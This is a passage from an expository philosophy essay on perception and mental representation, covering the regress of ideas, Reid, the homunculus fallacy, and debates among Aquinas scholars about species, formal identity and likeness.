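Somerville (2006), in *'The Table, Which We See'*, instead finds an ambiguity in Hume's grammar. "The table which we see" could distinguish one table from another, or it could refer to a table and add that we see it. Hume needs the first reading to contrast the table we see with the real one, but anyone who can identify a table whether or not he is looking at it must mean the second. If that is right, Hume's premises already assume the second table he is arguing for.

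### The regress

Reid's complaint that perceiving an idea is as mysterious as perceiving a hill suggests a more general argument. Suppose that awareness of anything requires awareness of an idea of it:

1. A person can be aware of a thing only by being aware of an idea of it.
2. A man is aware of a kettle.
3. So he is aware of an idea of the kettle.
4. But this idea is itself something he is aware of. By step 1, he can be aware of it only by being aware of a second idea, which is an idea of the first.
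5. The second idea requires a third in the same way, and so on without end.
6. If each awareness depends on a further one, and there is no last one, he never becomes aware of the kettle.
7. This contradicts step 2. So if anybody is aware of anything, step 1 is false.

Some endless series are harmless. If it is raining, it is true that it is raining, true that this is true, and so on for ever, but the rain makes all of these true. In the regress of ideas, each awareness has to come from the next one. This is more like trying to borrow ten pounds from a man who must first borrow it from his neighbour, who must first borrow it from another neighbour, and so on without end, so that nobody ever has the money to lend.

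A defender of ideas can stop the regress by replying that step 1 applies only to things outside the mind. A person needs an idea to be aware of a kettle, but is aware of the idea directly. This distinction isn't ad hoc. As Reid reports, Malebranche held that we perceive our own sensations and passions immediately, and that only external things need ideas to represent them.

The defender of ideas also concedes that a mind can be aware of something without an intermediary, and so must explain why it can be aware of ideas in this way but not of kettles. Saying that ideas are present to the mind doesn't explain this, as Arnauld's answer to Malebranche showed.

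Another possible reason is that a mind can know immediately only what resembles it in nature. The English philosopher John Norris argued that material things are too different in kind from the mind to be known immediately, and Reid answered that he could not understand this. Hamilton, who did understand it, thought that hardly any principle had influenced philosophy more and that nobody had ever proved it.

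The defender might appeal instead to certainty. A man can be wrong about whether there is a kettle in front of him, but perhaps he can't be wrong about how things seem. That would make him surer of how things seem than of how they are, but it wouldn't show that he learns about the kettle by first examining how it seems. Similarly, a man can be surer of his own name than of his wife's without having to work hers out from his.

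Hallucination gives the defender a better reason to posit ideas. A feverish man who seems to see a kettle on a bare table is not seeing a kettle, but one may want to say that he is still aware of something. If that something is an idea, perhaps a healthy man looking at a real kettle is aware of an idea too. The regress argument rebuts the claim that we need ideas because all awareness must go through something else, but the defender can still argue from particular cases like this one. Relationalists, who say that perceiving consists in a relation to the thing perceived, need a different account of hallucination.

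### The homunculus fallacy

The regress can return when people explain seeing by placing a viewer in the brain. Suppose someone says that a woman sees a kettle because her eyes form an image and her brain looks at it. We then need to explain how the brain looks at the image, and a smaller viewer inside the brain would raise the same difficulty.

In 1971 the philosopher Anthony Kenny named the "homunculus fallacy", after the Latin for "little man", and defined it as "the reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects". He started from Wittgenstein's remark that only human beings, and what behaves like them, can be said to see or be blind. He had in mind psychologists, physiologists and computer experts who say that brains or electrical systems see, decide or know.

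Kenny's charge and the regress argument are different objections. Balderas Rosas (2014) distinguishes three homunculus fallacies in cognitive science, and separates the mistake of ascribing to a part what belongs only to the whole from the further problems, such as regress, that come with an inner spectator. A scientist who writes that the visual cortex "decides" where an edge lies may be using a human word too freely, but a regress arises only if she explains the deciding by appeal to another decider just as intelligent.

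Cognitive scientists usually reply that sub-processes can be simpler than the whole. Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* describes their standard procedure of explaining the mind by positing "stupider" and stupider capacities until they reach some that are not intelligent at all. A system that recognises kettles might contain one part that finds outlines and another that compares them with stored shapes. The first part might consist of units that respond when one patch is brighter than the next. Such a unit doesn't need to know what a kettle is, so it doesn't need a viewer inside it.

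Figdor thinks it is not a fallacy to attribute the same capacity to a part as to the whole. For example, termites digest wood largely because microbes in their guts digest it. A biologist who says so has explained something about termites, even though she has not yet explained how the microbes do it.

The standard reply stops the regress by removing the inner spectator. Units that respond to brightness do not inspect an image, and the woman sees a kettle on the stove, not a picture in her cortex. It is harder to say whether enough simple units can add up to a state that is *about* a kettle. Critics think the procedure just assumes that aboutness can be built from parts that have none. The reply leaves this assumption unproven, though Kenny's definition does not refute it.

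### Does Reid explain perception himself?

Reid replaces ideas with an account of sensation and perception. For Reid, a sensation has no object distinct from itself, so a pain and the feeling of it are the same thing. Perception always has an external object, and it involves a conception of the object and an immediate belief that it exists. When he smells a rose, the pleasant smell he feels is a sensation. It makes him believe that the rose has a quality that causes the sensation, and this act of belief is his perception. The sensation is a natural sign of the quality but does not resemble it.

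Reid's sensations differ from ideas in that they are closer to a means of perception than to an object of it. When Reid touches a table and feels that it is hard, he normally pays no attention to the sensation. He writes that it "carries my thought immediately to the thing signified by it", and he forgets it at once. He can notice it with practice, but he doesn't have to notice it to learn that the table is hard. Reid does not treat the sensation as having content, and it leads to a thought about the table only because human nature works that way.

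Colour is more awkward for Reid. If the colour we are aware of is a sensation in the mind, and we see a table's shape by seeing where its colours begin and end, it is hard to say that we see the shape directly. Falkenstein presses this point on Hume's behalf. Reid held that people hardly attend to colour sensations and that colour words name the sensations' unknown causes in bodies. Falkenstein replies that, if so, people would not spend so much money on paint, clothes and cosmetics.

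Even without this difficulty, Reid's account takes aboutness for granted, because to conceive of a thing is already to have a thought about it. Suppose a man has one of two identical kettles in front of him, and either would produce the same sensations in him. He conceives of the one in front of him and believes that it exists. Reid can say that the man's belief would be wrong if the kettle were a hologram, and that people can conceive of things that never existed. But Reid does not say what makes the conception about this kettle rather than its twin, or how a conception can have an object that does not exist.

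Reid also uses the word "conception" ambiguously. *Thomas Reid on Linguistics and Philosophy of Language* (2025) notes that some scholars take his general terms to refer to conceptions, understood as mental entities, and attributes this reading to that ambiguity. If a conception were an inner thing that the mind considers, Reid would have reintroduced the ideas he rejected.

Reid says that perception, memory and imagination are simple, basic powers of the mind, and he admits that he offers no theory to replace the ones he rejects. His complaint that ideas explain nothing therefore sounds a little unfair, since these powers do not explain much either. Still, a defender of ideas also needs an unexplained power, that of perceiving ideas, and must posit the ideas as well, which Reid does not.

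### How far the objections reach

The regress argument works against representation as object because it assumes that a person is aware of the idea itself. A person is not aware of a representation as means, so there is no second awareness to explain and the regress does not start. A critic of representation as means needs a different argument, perhaps the one Wittgenstein developed, that any inner state, like a signpost, could be interpreted in several ways. Reid's request for an explanation still applies, because anyone who says that an inner state makes a man aware of a kettle should be able to say what makes that state about the kettle.

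Reid's objections apply less directly to representations as theoretical posits. Nobody is expected to find the map in a rat's brain by introspection, so it hardly matters that people are not conscious of such things. Reid would probably still have objected, since he insists against Leibniz that nobody perceives anything without being conscious of perceiving it, and he dismisses hypotheses in general as the daydreams of theorists. But a rule against all conjecture about unobserved things would have stopped Le Verrier from proposing Neptune. If the rule only requires eventual evidence, a psychologist can accept it and look for evidence by testing whether the rat takes the short cut that a map would show.

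## Aquinas on knowing a thing by receiving its form

Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), a Dominican friar and theologian, thought that we know a stone because its form comes to exist in us, and that what we know is the stone itself. He argued at length against the view that the immediate objects of perception are images in the mind. Reid believed that every philosopher from Plato to Hume had held that view. Pasnau (1997), in *Theories of cognition in the later Middle Ages*, finds Reid's claim astonishing, because hardly any medieval philosopher would have accepted the view.

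Aquinas took this idea from Aristotle. In *De Anima* II.12, Aristotle compares a sense to wax that takes the mark of a signet ring without taking any of its gold. Aquinas likewise says in the *Summa Theologica* that sight receives the colour of gold without receiving gold. In *De Anima* III.8, Aristotle says that when someone thinks of a stone, the form of the stone is in his soul, not the stone itself.

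### Form and matter

In Aristotle's philosophy, the form of a thing is what makes it the kind of thing it is, or gives it one of its features, and the matter is what has the form. In a bronze statue, the bronze is the matter and the shape is the form. But not all forms are shapes. Heat is a form, and so is whatever makes a horse a horse.

Brower and Brower-Toland (2008), in *Aquinas on Mental Representation*, explain that for Aquinas, in every change some matter or subject receives a form, such as heat, roundness or humanity. A kettle on the stove exists both before and after it becomes hot, so its change is *accidental*. When a fertilised egg becomes a human being, a new thing comes to exist, so that change is *substantial*.

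For Aquinas, coming to know something is an accidental change. A girl who sees a horse for the first time is still the same girl, but she is in a new state. Aquinas holds that she has received the horse's form. Since a kettle becomes hot by receiving the form of heat, he has to explain why the girl doesn't become a horse by receiving the form of a horse.

### Natural and intentional existence

Aquinas answers that a form can exist in two ways. Heat has *natural existence* in the kettle, and makes it hot. When somebody feels the kettle's heat, heat has *intentional existence* in her sense of touch, and makes her aware of heat. Heat often exists in a person in both ways at once. When she holds her hand near a hot kettle, her hand warms up and she feels the warmth. But Brower and Brower-Toland point out that a person can become hot without being aware of heat, and vice versa.

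Many readers take Aquinas to mean that one and the same form exists in both ways, a claim known as *formal identity*. Pinheiro da Silva quotes the American scholar Norman Kretzmann's version: "What is instantiated on my desk and in my intellect is just the same". Only the form's way of existing differs. The British philosopher Peter Geach similarly wrote that a thought of an X differs from an actual X because X-ness occurs in the thought in this special way.

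If this is right, Aquinas has an answer to Berkeley's complaint that an idea can be like nothing but an idea. A photograph of a horse is ink on paper, and we can ask how well it matches the horse. But a girl who understands what a horse is has in her mind the very form that makes the animal a horse, so no second thing, with a nature of its own, has to resemble the horse.

However, the theory "totally depends on the philosophy of Forms", as Charles Taylor says in a remark quoted by Pinheiro da Silva. A biologist who explains horses by their cells and ancestry may doubt that they have a form, a single thing that could exist both in a field and in a mind.

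It is also unclear how much the phrase "intentional existence" explains. It marks the difference between feeling heat and being hot, but does not explain why a form that exists in this way should make anyone aware of anything. The wax example does not help, because the wax really takes on the shape of the ring's design, so the shape has natural existence in it. Aquinas thinks that the air between a horse and an eye receives the species of the horse's colour, yet air sees nothing. Brower and Brower-Toland conclude that for him a species produces knowledge only in something capable of knowing. They think that Aquinas never meant to explain aboutness by sameness of form, although other scholars read him differently.

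### From the horse to the word "horse"

Suppose the girl sees a white horse in a field and comes to understand what a horse is. On Aquinas's account, this happens in six steps:

1. **Sensible species.** The horse acts on her senses. Her sight receives a likeness of its colour, and her hearing a likeness of its sound.
2. **Phantasm.** An internal sense, which has an organ in the brain, combines these into a likeness of this particular horse. *Aquinas on Mind and Intellect* gives the example of a power that puts together the separate likenesses of a tree.
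3. **Abstraction.** The *agent intellect*, the mind's power to make things intelligible, separates what belongs to being a horse from what belongs only to this one, such as its position in the field.
4. **Intelligible species.** The *possible intellect*, the mind's power to receive forms, receives the form of a horse without those individual features.
5. **Act of understanding.** By means of this species, she understands what a horse is.
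6. **Inner word.** She forms a definition, or a statement such as "a horse is an animal", which she can express in speech.

Aquinas needs the agent intellect to explain how the second step leads to the fourth. He thinks the intellect, unlike the senses, has no bodily organ. A colour can act on an eye because both are bodily, but a phantasm exists in an organ and so cannot by itself act on the intellect. The mind therefore needs an active power of its own.

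Ayala (2018) argues that the agent intellect gives the horse's nature a new, abstracted way of existing, but that the content of what the girl understands comes from horses. Nothing travels from the brain to the intellect in this process. In Question 85 of the first part of the *Summa*, *The Mode and Order of Intellective Understanding*, Aquinas denies that abstraction moves a form from one place to another, as one might move a body.

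Aquinas also considers the objection that abstraction must falsify things. Every real horse has a particular size and place, so an intellect that leaves these out seems to understand horses as they are not. He replies that leaving something out is different from denying it. I can think about an apple's colour without thinking about the apple and make no mistake, but I would be wrong to say that the colour exists apart from any apple. He believes that Plato confused the two, and so concluded that universals exist on their own.

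How much the mind can leave out depends on what it is thinking about. To understand what a man is, I can ignore a particular man's flesh and bones, but not flesh and bones altogether, because having them is part of being a man. In mathematics I can go further and think about a line without any of the qualities we sense, such as heat or hardness.

Abstraction lets Aquinas explain simply how a thought can present a thing under only one aspect. If something is both white and sweet, sight registers the whiteness and taste the sweetness, because each receives a different form. The whole thing remains outside the knower, who has taken in only part of it.

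Aquinas has a harder time explaining why a thought is about one object rather than another just like it. Two identical kettles have the same form, so a form in the mind cannot fit one better than the other. He can appeal to the senses. Brower and Brower-Toland explain that, for Aquinas, sensory states are about particular things because those things act on the sense organs. A man remembers his own kettle because his phantasm came from that kettle. Formal identity may explain why the man's thought is about a kettle, but Aquinas needs a causal connection to explain why it is about this one.

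### Two arguments that the species is not what we know

Locke would have agreed that something in the mind stands for the horse, but he would have added that the mind perceives this representation first. Aquinas knew of a similar view, that we know only what our powers of knowing receive, and he gives two arguments against it in the second article of Question 85.

His first argument is about science:

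1. The things we understand are the things the sciences are about.
2. If we understood only species in our own minds, every science would be about those species.
3. But the sciences are about things outside the mind.
4. So what we understand is not, in the first place, a species.

In *Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas makes an exception for logic and metaphysics, which do study such things as species, whereas a vet studies horses.

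Berkeley would reject the third step, since for him horses are collections of ideas. Locke could reply that a vet perceives ideas, but that her science is about horses because her ideas stand for them. This reply is hard to reconcile with his statement that our knowledge is only about our ideas. Still, the argument refutes only those theories of inner objects on which we know such objects and nothing else.

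The second argument is about error. If taste perceived only the impression made on the tongue, a healthy man who judges honey sweet and a man with a diseased tongue who judges it bitter would both be right, because each would be judging only his own impression. Aquinas says that every opinion would then be true, and that contradictory opinions would be true at the same time.

The last step does not follow. If each man is talking about his own impression, they are not contradicting each other, any more than two people who say "my coat is green" and "my coat is brown". But this hardly helps the view, because we wanted to say that the two men disagree about the honey and that one of them is mistaken, and the view allows neither claim.

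Here too, a defender of ideas can reply that both men are right about their impressions, but that the sick man goes wrong when he infers that the honey itself is bitter. He must then concede that people can make judgements about honey, and so do not know only their own impressions. Aquinas's argument forces this concession, but showing that awareness of the impression does not come first requires a further argument, such as Reid's demand for evidence that anyone perceives these intermediaries at all.

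Aquinas concludes that the species is that *by which* we understand, not *what* we understand. He supports this with a comparison that clarifies his position but does not prove it. Some actions, like heating, affect an external thing, while others, like seeing and understanding, remain in whoever does them. Both kinds come from a form in the agent. A fire heats water by its own heat, which is a likeness of the heat it produces. One might add that the fire heats the water and not its own heat, just as the girl sees the horse and not the likeness by which she sees it.

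In *Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas uses the same distinction against Averroes, a twelfth-century philosopher from Muslim Spain who held that all human beings share a single intellect. One argument for this view starts from a teacher and a pupil who both understand what a horse is. If each has their own intellect, there are two species, one in each mind. But then they seem to understand two individual things, when they should both understand one general nature.

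Aquinas answers that there can be two species and one thing understood. Two people can see the same man, although each has an image of him in their own eyes. The problem arises only if we mistake the species for the thing understood. If teacher and pupil are each immediately aware only of their own ideas, as the way of ideas holds, it is hard to explain how they can be thinking about the same thing.

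### Awareness of other things comes first

In New Advent's *Question 87. How the intellectual soul knows itself and all within itself*, Aquinas says that the human mind first knows the nature of some material thing, then its own act of knowing that thing, and through this act, itself. Before it understands anything, the mind is only a capacity to understand, so it has nothing to find when it turns to itself. Descartes holds the reverse, that a person can know his own mind before he knows whether there are any bodies.

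So a person learns that they have a mind by noticing that they understand something, such as a stone. This is easy, and they can hardly be wrong about it. Learning what *kind* of thing a mind is takes "a careful and subtle inquiry", and Aquinas observes that many people have got the answer wrong.

Aquinas also discusses a regress in which I know a stone by one act, know that act by a second, seem to need a third to know the second, and so on. He accepts that the acts are distinct and that the series could continue without limit. This is harmless because I understand the stone in the first act, whether or not I go on to the second. In the regress of ideas, by contrast, a person has to complete the whole series before being aware of anything. Likewise, we know the species only when we reflect, after we have understood something else by means of it.

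Aquinas's account of awareness is relational in a further sense. In Question 13 of the *Summa*, he holds that some relations are real on one side only. If I walk round a column, it is on my right and then on my left, but the column has not changed. Similarly, when the girl comes to know what a horse is, something real in her relates her to horses, but horses do not change. A horse has to reflect light into her eyes for her to see it, but it would reflect the same light if she were facing the other way.

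Aquinas's account helps with the dispute between Reid and Hamilton over the walls of Reid's room, because Aquinas can say both that the walls affect Reid's eyes and that being seen does not change the walls.

### Poinsot's two kinds of sign

John Poinsot (1589–1644), a Dominican follower of Aquinas, developed this account into a theory of signs in a 1632 treatise, nine years before Descartes published the *Meditations*. Kemple (2025), in *The Doctrine of Signs in John Poinsot*, traces the theory's background to Augustine, whose definition of a sign covered both natural and cultural signs. But it also required a sign to make an impression on the senses, which smoke and spoken words do but thoughts do not.

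Poinsot drops this requirement and distinguishes two kinds of sign. An *instrumental sign* makes something else known only to someone who first notices the sign. A walker has to see smoke before he can learn from it that there is a fire. A *formal sign* makes something else known without anyone having to notice the sign first. Poinsot's main example is a concept, which Aquinas calls the inner word. When the girl thinks about horses, she does not examine her concept of a horse and conclude that there are such animals. Poinsot does not count the intelligible species as a formal sign, because it starts the act of understanding, while she forms the concept in that act.

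So even if Locke was right that the mind needs signs of things, they do not have to be signs it perceives.

The best argument for formal signs is that instrumental signs face the same regress as ideas, so we must know some things without first noticing a sign. Poinsot infers that some signs work unnoticed. But Reid could accept the argument and conclude that some awareness needs no signs at all. The regress shows that we don't have to perceive anything between us and what we know, but it cannot show that a concept is involved.

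### Deely's relations, and Vulcan again

The American philosopher John Deely (1942–2017), who translated Poinsot's treatise, thought it also solved the problem of thinking about what does not exist. In *From semiosis to semioethics*, Deely (2008) holds that a sign, strictly speaking, is a relation among three terms, such as smoke, the fire it signifies, and whoever or whatever it signifies the fire to. The smoke is only the sign's vehicle. We can see the smoke but not the relation, just as we cannot see that a man is somebody's son by looking at him.

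Deely then claims that any relation "remains exactly what it is essentially" when circumstances make it depend on a mind. Most other things are very different when they exist only in thought. Imaginary heat, for example, cannot boil water. Hoffmeyer (2016), in *Scholasticism*, quotes an earlier statement of this view of relations, that only circumstances outside a relation determine whether it is physical or mental.

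Suppose a woman is thinking about her friend in Lima, not knowing that the friend died an hour ago. Her thought is still about her friend. It seems natural to say, as Deely does, that the relation is in itself the same as before, though it used to connect her with an existing person and now holds only in thought.

Vulcan, the planet that Le Verrier proposed to explain Mercury's motion, is a harder test. Deely could say that Le Verrier's concept of Vulcan related him to Vulcan just as his concept of Neptune related him to Neptune. On this view, the fact that only Neptune existed is a fact about the solar system, not about the relation. This fits the history, since Le Verrier could not have told by examining his thoughts which planet was real. But it requires giving up the principle that a relation can hold only between things that exist, at least for relations in thought.

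We still need to know what makes the relation a relation to *Vulcan*. In his article on relations, Aquinas says that reason forms relations between what exists and what does not by apprehending the non-existent thing as one of the terms. But to apprehend Vulcan is already to think about it. So the relation cannot explain how Le Verrier could think about Vulcan, because it exists only if he is already doing so.

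Deely might reply that the relation depends on Le Verrier's concept, which really existed as a quality of his mind. We would then need to know what made it a concept of Vulcan. It cannot have received its form from Vulcan, because Vulcan did not exist.

Aquinas offers a partial answer. He says that the imagination can form an image of something nobody has ever seen, and that the intellect can combine what it has already understood. Le Verrier had learned from real cases what planets and orbits are, and he combined what he had learned. This explains how his thought could have content, but the content is general, and any planet in the right orbit would have fitted it. Aquinas's account is therefore close to Russell's theory of descriptions, and he must answer Crane's objections to that theory.

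### How a mind that receives forms can be wrong

If knowing a thing is having its form, error may seem impossible, because the form is either present or absent. Aquinas discusses error, with examples, in the sixth article of *Question 85. The mode and order of understanding* (New Advent translation).

Aquinas starts with the senses. Each sense has a proper object, such as colour for sight, and is reliable about it unless something is wrong with the organ. Honey tastes bitter to a man with a fever because the illness has affected his tongue. We are more easily wrong about size and shape, which more than one sense can detect, as when the Sun looks a foot across. We are even more easily wrong when we go beyond what a sense detects and say what the thing is. Someone might take vinegar for honey, for example, because they are the same colour.

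This gives Aquinas a reason, which the theory of causes and ideas lacked, to say that the sick man is wrong and not just different. The tongue has a function, and during a fever it performs that function badly. The explanation works only if we can say what the tongue is for without first deciding which tastes are correct. It also seems to make healthy senses too reliable, since a grey kettle can look white under a strong lamp to someone with healthy eyes.

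Aquinas holds that the intellect can go wrong when it combines or separates things in a judgement, but not when it simply grasps what a thing is. For example, Le Verrier was mistaken in judging that there was a planet inside Mercury's orbit, but not in conceiving of one.

People do seem to be mistaken about what things are, though. For centuries many believed that whales were fish. Aquinas can treat this mistake as a hidden judgement, since he allows that someone may apply the definition of one thing to another, such as the definition of a circle to a triangle. Someone who thinks that a whale is a fish more or less understands what a fish is, but wrongly applies that understanding to the whale.

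Aquinas also thinks knowledge starts out vague and becomes more exact. When we see something from far away, we first see that it is a body, then an animal, then a man, and finally Socrates. So the man who is wrong about whales may still be right that they are animals, and this gives his mistake a subject.

A person can think about a thing without knowing what kind of thing it is. In an old legend, Saint Brendan's sailors land on a whale, take it for an island and light a fire on its back. They understand that it is a body, and very little else. If they say "this island is moving", they are talking about the whale because they are standing on it, even though nothing in their minds corresponds to what makes it a whale.

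## Whether Aquinas's theory is free of representations

Aquinas held that we know a horse by means of a species, and that what we know is the horse. This seems to put him on Reid's side against Locke. But the species is a likeness of the horse in the mind, and Brower and Brower-Toland point out that Aquinas often uses the word as a synonym for "representation". Scholars therefore disagree about whether he did without inner representations or gave them a different role than Locke did.

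### O'Callaghan's three theses

John O'Callaghan argues in *Thomist Realism and the Linguistic Turn* (2003) that Aquinas did without them. He thinks representationalists are committed to three theses:

1. The mind contains things, such as pictures or appearances, that represent things outside it. He calls this the Third Thing Thesis, because it adds a third thing to the mind and the world.
2. When the mind thinks, it attends first to these inner things. This is the Introspectibility Thesis.
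3. No intrinsic or necessary relation connects the inner things with what they represent. This is the Internalist Thesis.

O'Callaghan argues against the Third Thing Thesis that, for Aquinas, a concept is just the intellect's activity of grasping a thing. Similarly, when a woman picks up a pen, her hand takes on a certain shape, but the shape is not a third object between her hand and the pen. O'Callaghan argues against the Introspectibility Thesis by citing Aquinas's claim that the species is that by which we understand.

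O'Callaghan finds the same contrast with Locke in Aquinas's account of words. He argues that Aquinas took the word "horse" to signify horses, and brought in the concept only because "horse" is a general word and there is no general horse for it to name. Many readers have instead taken Aristotle's statement that words signify thoughts, and that thoughts are likenesses of things, to mean that "horse" stands first for a concept.

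O'Callaghan's case against the Internalist Thesis is weaker. He relies on the claims that a concept is formally identical with the thing conceived and that people acquire their concepts by interacting causally with their surroundings. But where a concept came from doesn't make its connection to the thing necessary. A boot may have made a hollow in the mud, but somebody could have made the same hollow with a trowel. Brower and Brower-Toland say that abstraction shows at best that concepts depend causally on things. On their reading, Aquinas leaves open the possibility that God could produce the concept of a horse directly in someone who had never encountered one.

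They still think that a concept of a horse is about horses by its nature. If horses exist, it refers to them, and if none exist, it would refer to them if they did. So the Internalist Thesis conflates whether a concept could have had a different content with whether it could have had its content in a world without horses. Aquinas can answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

Even if Aquinas rejects all three theses, he may still accept representations as means.

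### Three models of a species

In *Id Quo Cognoscimus* (2008), Pasnau argues that for Aquinas we perceive and think about external things, but do so by grasping an inner representation of them. He had argued for this in 1997, and admits that as far as he knows he has persuaded nobody.

The Latin phrase in his title means "that by which we cognize", and it leaves open how the species does its work. Suppose that a man who was seeing nothing now sees a red fire truck. Pasnau distinguishes three models of what the species might be:

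- **The adjectival model.** The species is the state his sight is in when it sees the truck.
- **The actualizer model.** The species is something distinct that puts his sight into that state.
- **The object model.** The species puts his sight into that state because his sight somehow grasps the species.

O'Callaghan's comparison with the shape of a hand fits the adjectival model. On that model, the species cannot be what the man sees, because what he sees must help cause his seeing, and the species exists only once he is seeing.

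Pasnau objects that the adjectival model makes the existence of species trivial, because nobody denies that a man who sees a truck is in a state of seeing it. Yet the Franciscans Peter John Olivi (1247/48–98) and William Ockham (about 1285–1347) denied that species exist, and their opponents did not accuse them of denying the obvious.

He supports this with a later dispute about forms in general. Peter Auriol, a contemporary of Ockham, held that the form of redness is simply a thing's being red, rather than something that makes it red. He argued that if the form had to put a further redness in the thing, we could ask what joins that redness to the thing, and so on without end. Later scholastics almost unanimously rejected his view. John Capreolus, a fifteenth-century follower of Aquinas, and Francisco Suárez both held that a form is distinct from the actuality it gives its subject. So a scholastic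 reader would probably have expected a species to be more than a state of the mind.

If the species is distinct from the power that receives it, we can ask how the two are related. Pasnau thinks it natural to call the relation cognitive, since Aristotelians commonly held that cognition just is the reception of such a form by such a power. A truck does not perceive redness when it becomes red. Pasnau explains that sight, unlike a truck, is a power of knowing, so it knows when it receives a form.

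This shows that an Aristotelian could hold the object model, but gives little reason to prefer it to the actualizer model. Dye turns cloth red without being an object of perception, and a species might make sight see in a similar way. Aquinas's comparison with fire, which heats water by its own heat, suggests the same, because a fire does not perceive its heat. Pasnau also allows that Aquinas, who wrote before the dispute over forms became explicit, may have held the adjectival model or had no settled view.

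Aquinas gives different answers about whether the intellect first understands a thing or the thing's likeness. In his early commentary on Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, he says that the likeness in the intellect is understood first, and the thing is understood second, through the likeness. In the *Summa* he puts the thing first and the species second. The *Summa* probably deserves more weight, since it is later and addresses this question directly. But the early passage shows that the object model is not just a modern misunderstanding.

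Dominik Perler, a historian of medieval philosophy, takes a position in between. As Pasnau reports it, Perler distinguishes a strong sense of "apprehend", in which the species would be the immediate object of knowledge, from a weaker sense in which the intellect grasps the species in order to know something else. He rejects the strong claim and accepts the weak one. He adds that this puts no barrier between the intellect and the thing, because the intellect grasps the very form that exists in the thing. Pasnau thinks that he and Perler largely agree, except that he does not believe sameness of form is enough for direct knowledge of things.

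### Whether the mind and the horse share a form

The Scottish philosopher John Haldane makes the strongest claim about sameness of form. He holds that a mind thinks of a thing only when it is "formally identical with it", and that no representations come between a thinker and what he is thinking about. He hopes this answers the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued that mental images and words have no more necessary connection with things than pictures on paper do, and who called the contrary belief "a survival of magical thinking". Haldane can reply that if the form of the horse is itself in someone's mind, the thought needs no magical connection to horses.

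It is doubtful that Aquinas held this view. If a single form is in the girl's mind and in every horse, it is a universal that exists in many things at once. But Brower and Brower-Toland quote Aquinas's statement that "no humanity outside the soul is common to many". For him, Socrates and Plato each have their own humanity, and the two are similar.

They also doubt that the view achieves what Haldane wants it to. If a girl thinks of horses, then the form of a horse exists in her mind, but it doesn't follow that the form exists in any field. Haldane adds that a form can exist in a mind only if it has first existed naturally in something. They call this ad hoc and find nothing like it in Aquinas.

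Putnam also objected that things have no single privileged form for the mind to share. Suppose scientists built an animal, molecule by molecule, exactly like a horse. A physiologist might call it a horse because of its structure, while someone who classifies animals by ancestry might not. If both classifications are legitimate, it is hard to say which gives the form that makes a horse a horse.

Haldane can reply that the animal has the structure but lacks the ancestry, so the two classifications pick out different real features, and a mind can receive either. This reply fits Aquinas's view that a knower may take in only part of what a thing is. However, it gives up his view that the intellect grasps what a horse is, and not merely one of several equally good ways of sorting animals.

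Many Thomists, including O'Callaghan, defend a more modest kind of sameness. Socrates' humanity and Plato's humanity are two forms that are exactly the same considered in themselves and differ only because they belong to different matter. The form in the mind may be the same as the form in the horse in this way, as a second instance of one kind.

Brower and Brower-Toland object that the species can't be the same in kind as the nature of a horse, because Aquinas classifies the species as a quality of the mind, like a skill or a habit. The nature of a horse is what makes the animal a horse. It is not a quality, because without it there would be no animal to have qualities. Saying that the mind possesses the form in a special, intentional way doesn't help, since the way someone possesses a thing doesn't change what kind of thing it is.

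### Likeness without sameness

Aquinas could say instead that the species merely resembles the thing. Claude Panaccio, who thinks Aquinas's theory must in the end be read as representationalist, understands this likeness as a match in structure. A map of the London Underground, for example, looks nothing like a railway, but its lines and dots correspond to tunnels and stations. According to Brower and Brower-Toland, Panaccio holds that any such correspondence, however abstract, is enough for likeness.

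They reply that he has not shown that there is one. We can compare the parts of a map with the parts of a railway, but it is unclear what parts a quality of an immaterial mind would have. Likeness is also symmetrical. If a concept resembles a horse, the horse resembles the concept, yet horses are not about concepts.

Brower and Brower-Toland conclude that for Aquinas this likeness cannot be analysed any further. Their best evidence is a passage in his *Disputed Questions on Truth*, where he says that two things can be alike by agreeing in nature or by one representing the other, and that knowledge requires only the second kind of likeness. So he explains the likeness in terms of representation rather than the reverse. A species is about its object by its very nature, and its aboutness does not consist in anything more basic.

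They add that this aboutness is not a relation. A relation would require both of its terms to exist, and Aquinas thinks we have concepts of centaurs and goat-stags, which do not exist. Their reading explains thoughts about Vulcan more easily than Deely's does, since a concept can be about a planet whether or not the planet exists.

On this reading, however, the theory explains much less. If we ask why a certain species is about horses and not cows, the answer is that being about horses is its nature. That may be true, but it explains very little about how a mind comes to be about anything. Brower and Brower-Toland reply that every theory has to take something as basic, and that theirs adds no further mystery. This is a fair defence of their interpretation, but it also means that Aquinas's talk of receiving forms only describes aboutness, though it seemed to explain it.

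There is a further cost for materialists. The philosopher John Haugeland argued that no single patch of matter can mean exactly one thing purely because of its own physical structure. If he is right, these three claims cannot all be true:

- Some mental states are about things in virtue of their own nature alone.
- Nothing material is about anything in virtue of its own nature alone.
- Everything is material.

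Haugeland rejects the first claim and Searle the second. Aquinas rejects the third, because he thinks the intellect is immaterial. A materialist who borrows Aquinas's account of concepts must show that Haugeland is wrong about matter.

A more radical reading denies that species represent anything. Aquinas says that all cognition occurs through the "assimilation" of the knower to the thing known. He may mean only that the girl becomes like the horse that acts on her, much as a kettle becomes like the fire that heats it. The species would then be the change in her, and it would no more represent the horse than the kettle's heat represents the fire. Species would also naturally vary with the kind of knower being changed. Cory, in *Embodied vs. Non-Embodied Modes of Knowing in Aquinas*, connects different intelligible species with different kinds of intellect.

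This reading avoids the question of how a species gets its content, but its defenders have to explain why becoming like a horse makes the girl aware of a horse when becoming hot does not make a kettle aware of fire. It also fits badly with the passage in the *Disputed Questions on Truth* where Aquinas says that the likeness required for knowledge is representation.

### Durand's dilemma

Durand of St.-Pourçain, a Dominican who wrote in the decades after Aquinas's death, thought that when someone sees a horse, the horse is present to them and no species needs to represent it. He argued that a species would have to be a kind of image, and that we notice an image before it leads us to anything else, as we have to see a statue of Hercules before it can make us think of Hercules. But we don't notice a species before we see a horse.

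Capreolus replied that Durand had confused two kinds of image. We have to notice a mirror to see things in it, but we can see things by means of a species without noticing the species. Poinsot later drew a similar distinction between two kinds of sign. Hartman (2013), in *Durand of St.-Pourçain and Thomas Aquinas on Representation*, shows that Capreolus's reply is unfair, because Durand draws the same distinction himself in another text. In Hartman's view, Durand is asking his opponents to justify the distinction. Familiar representations, such as words and statues, represent things to people who notice them, so anyone who believes in a representation that nobody notices ought to explain how it works.

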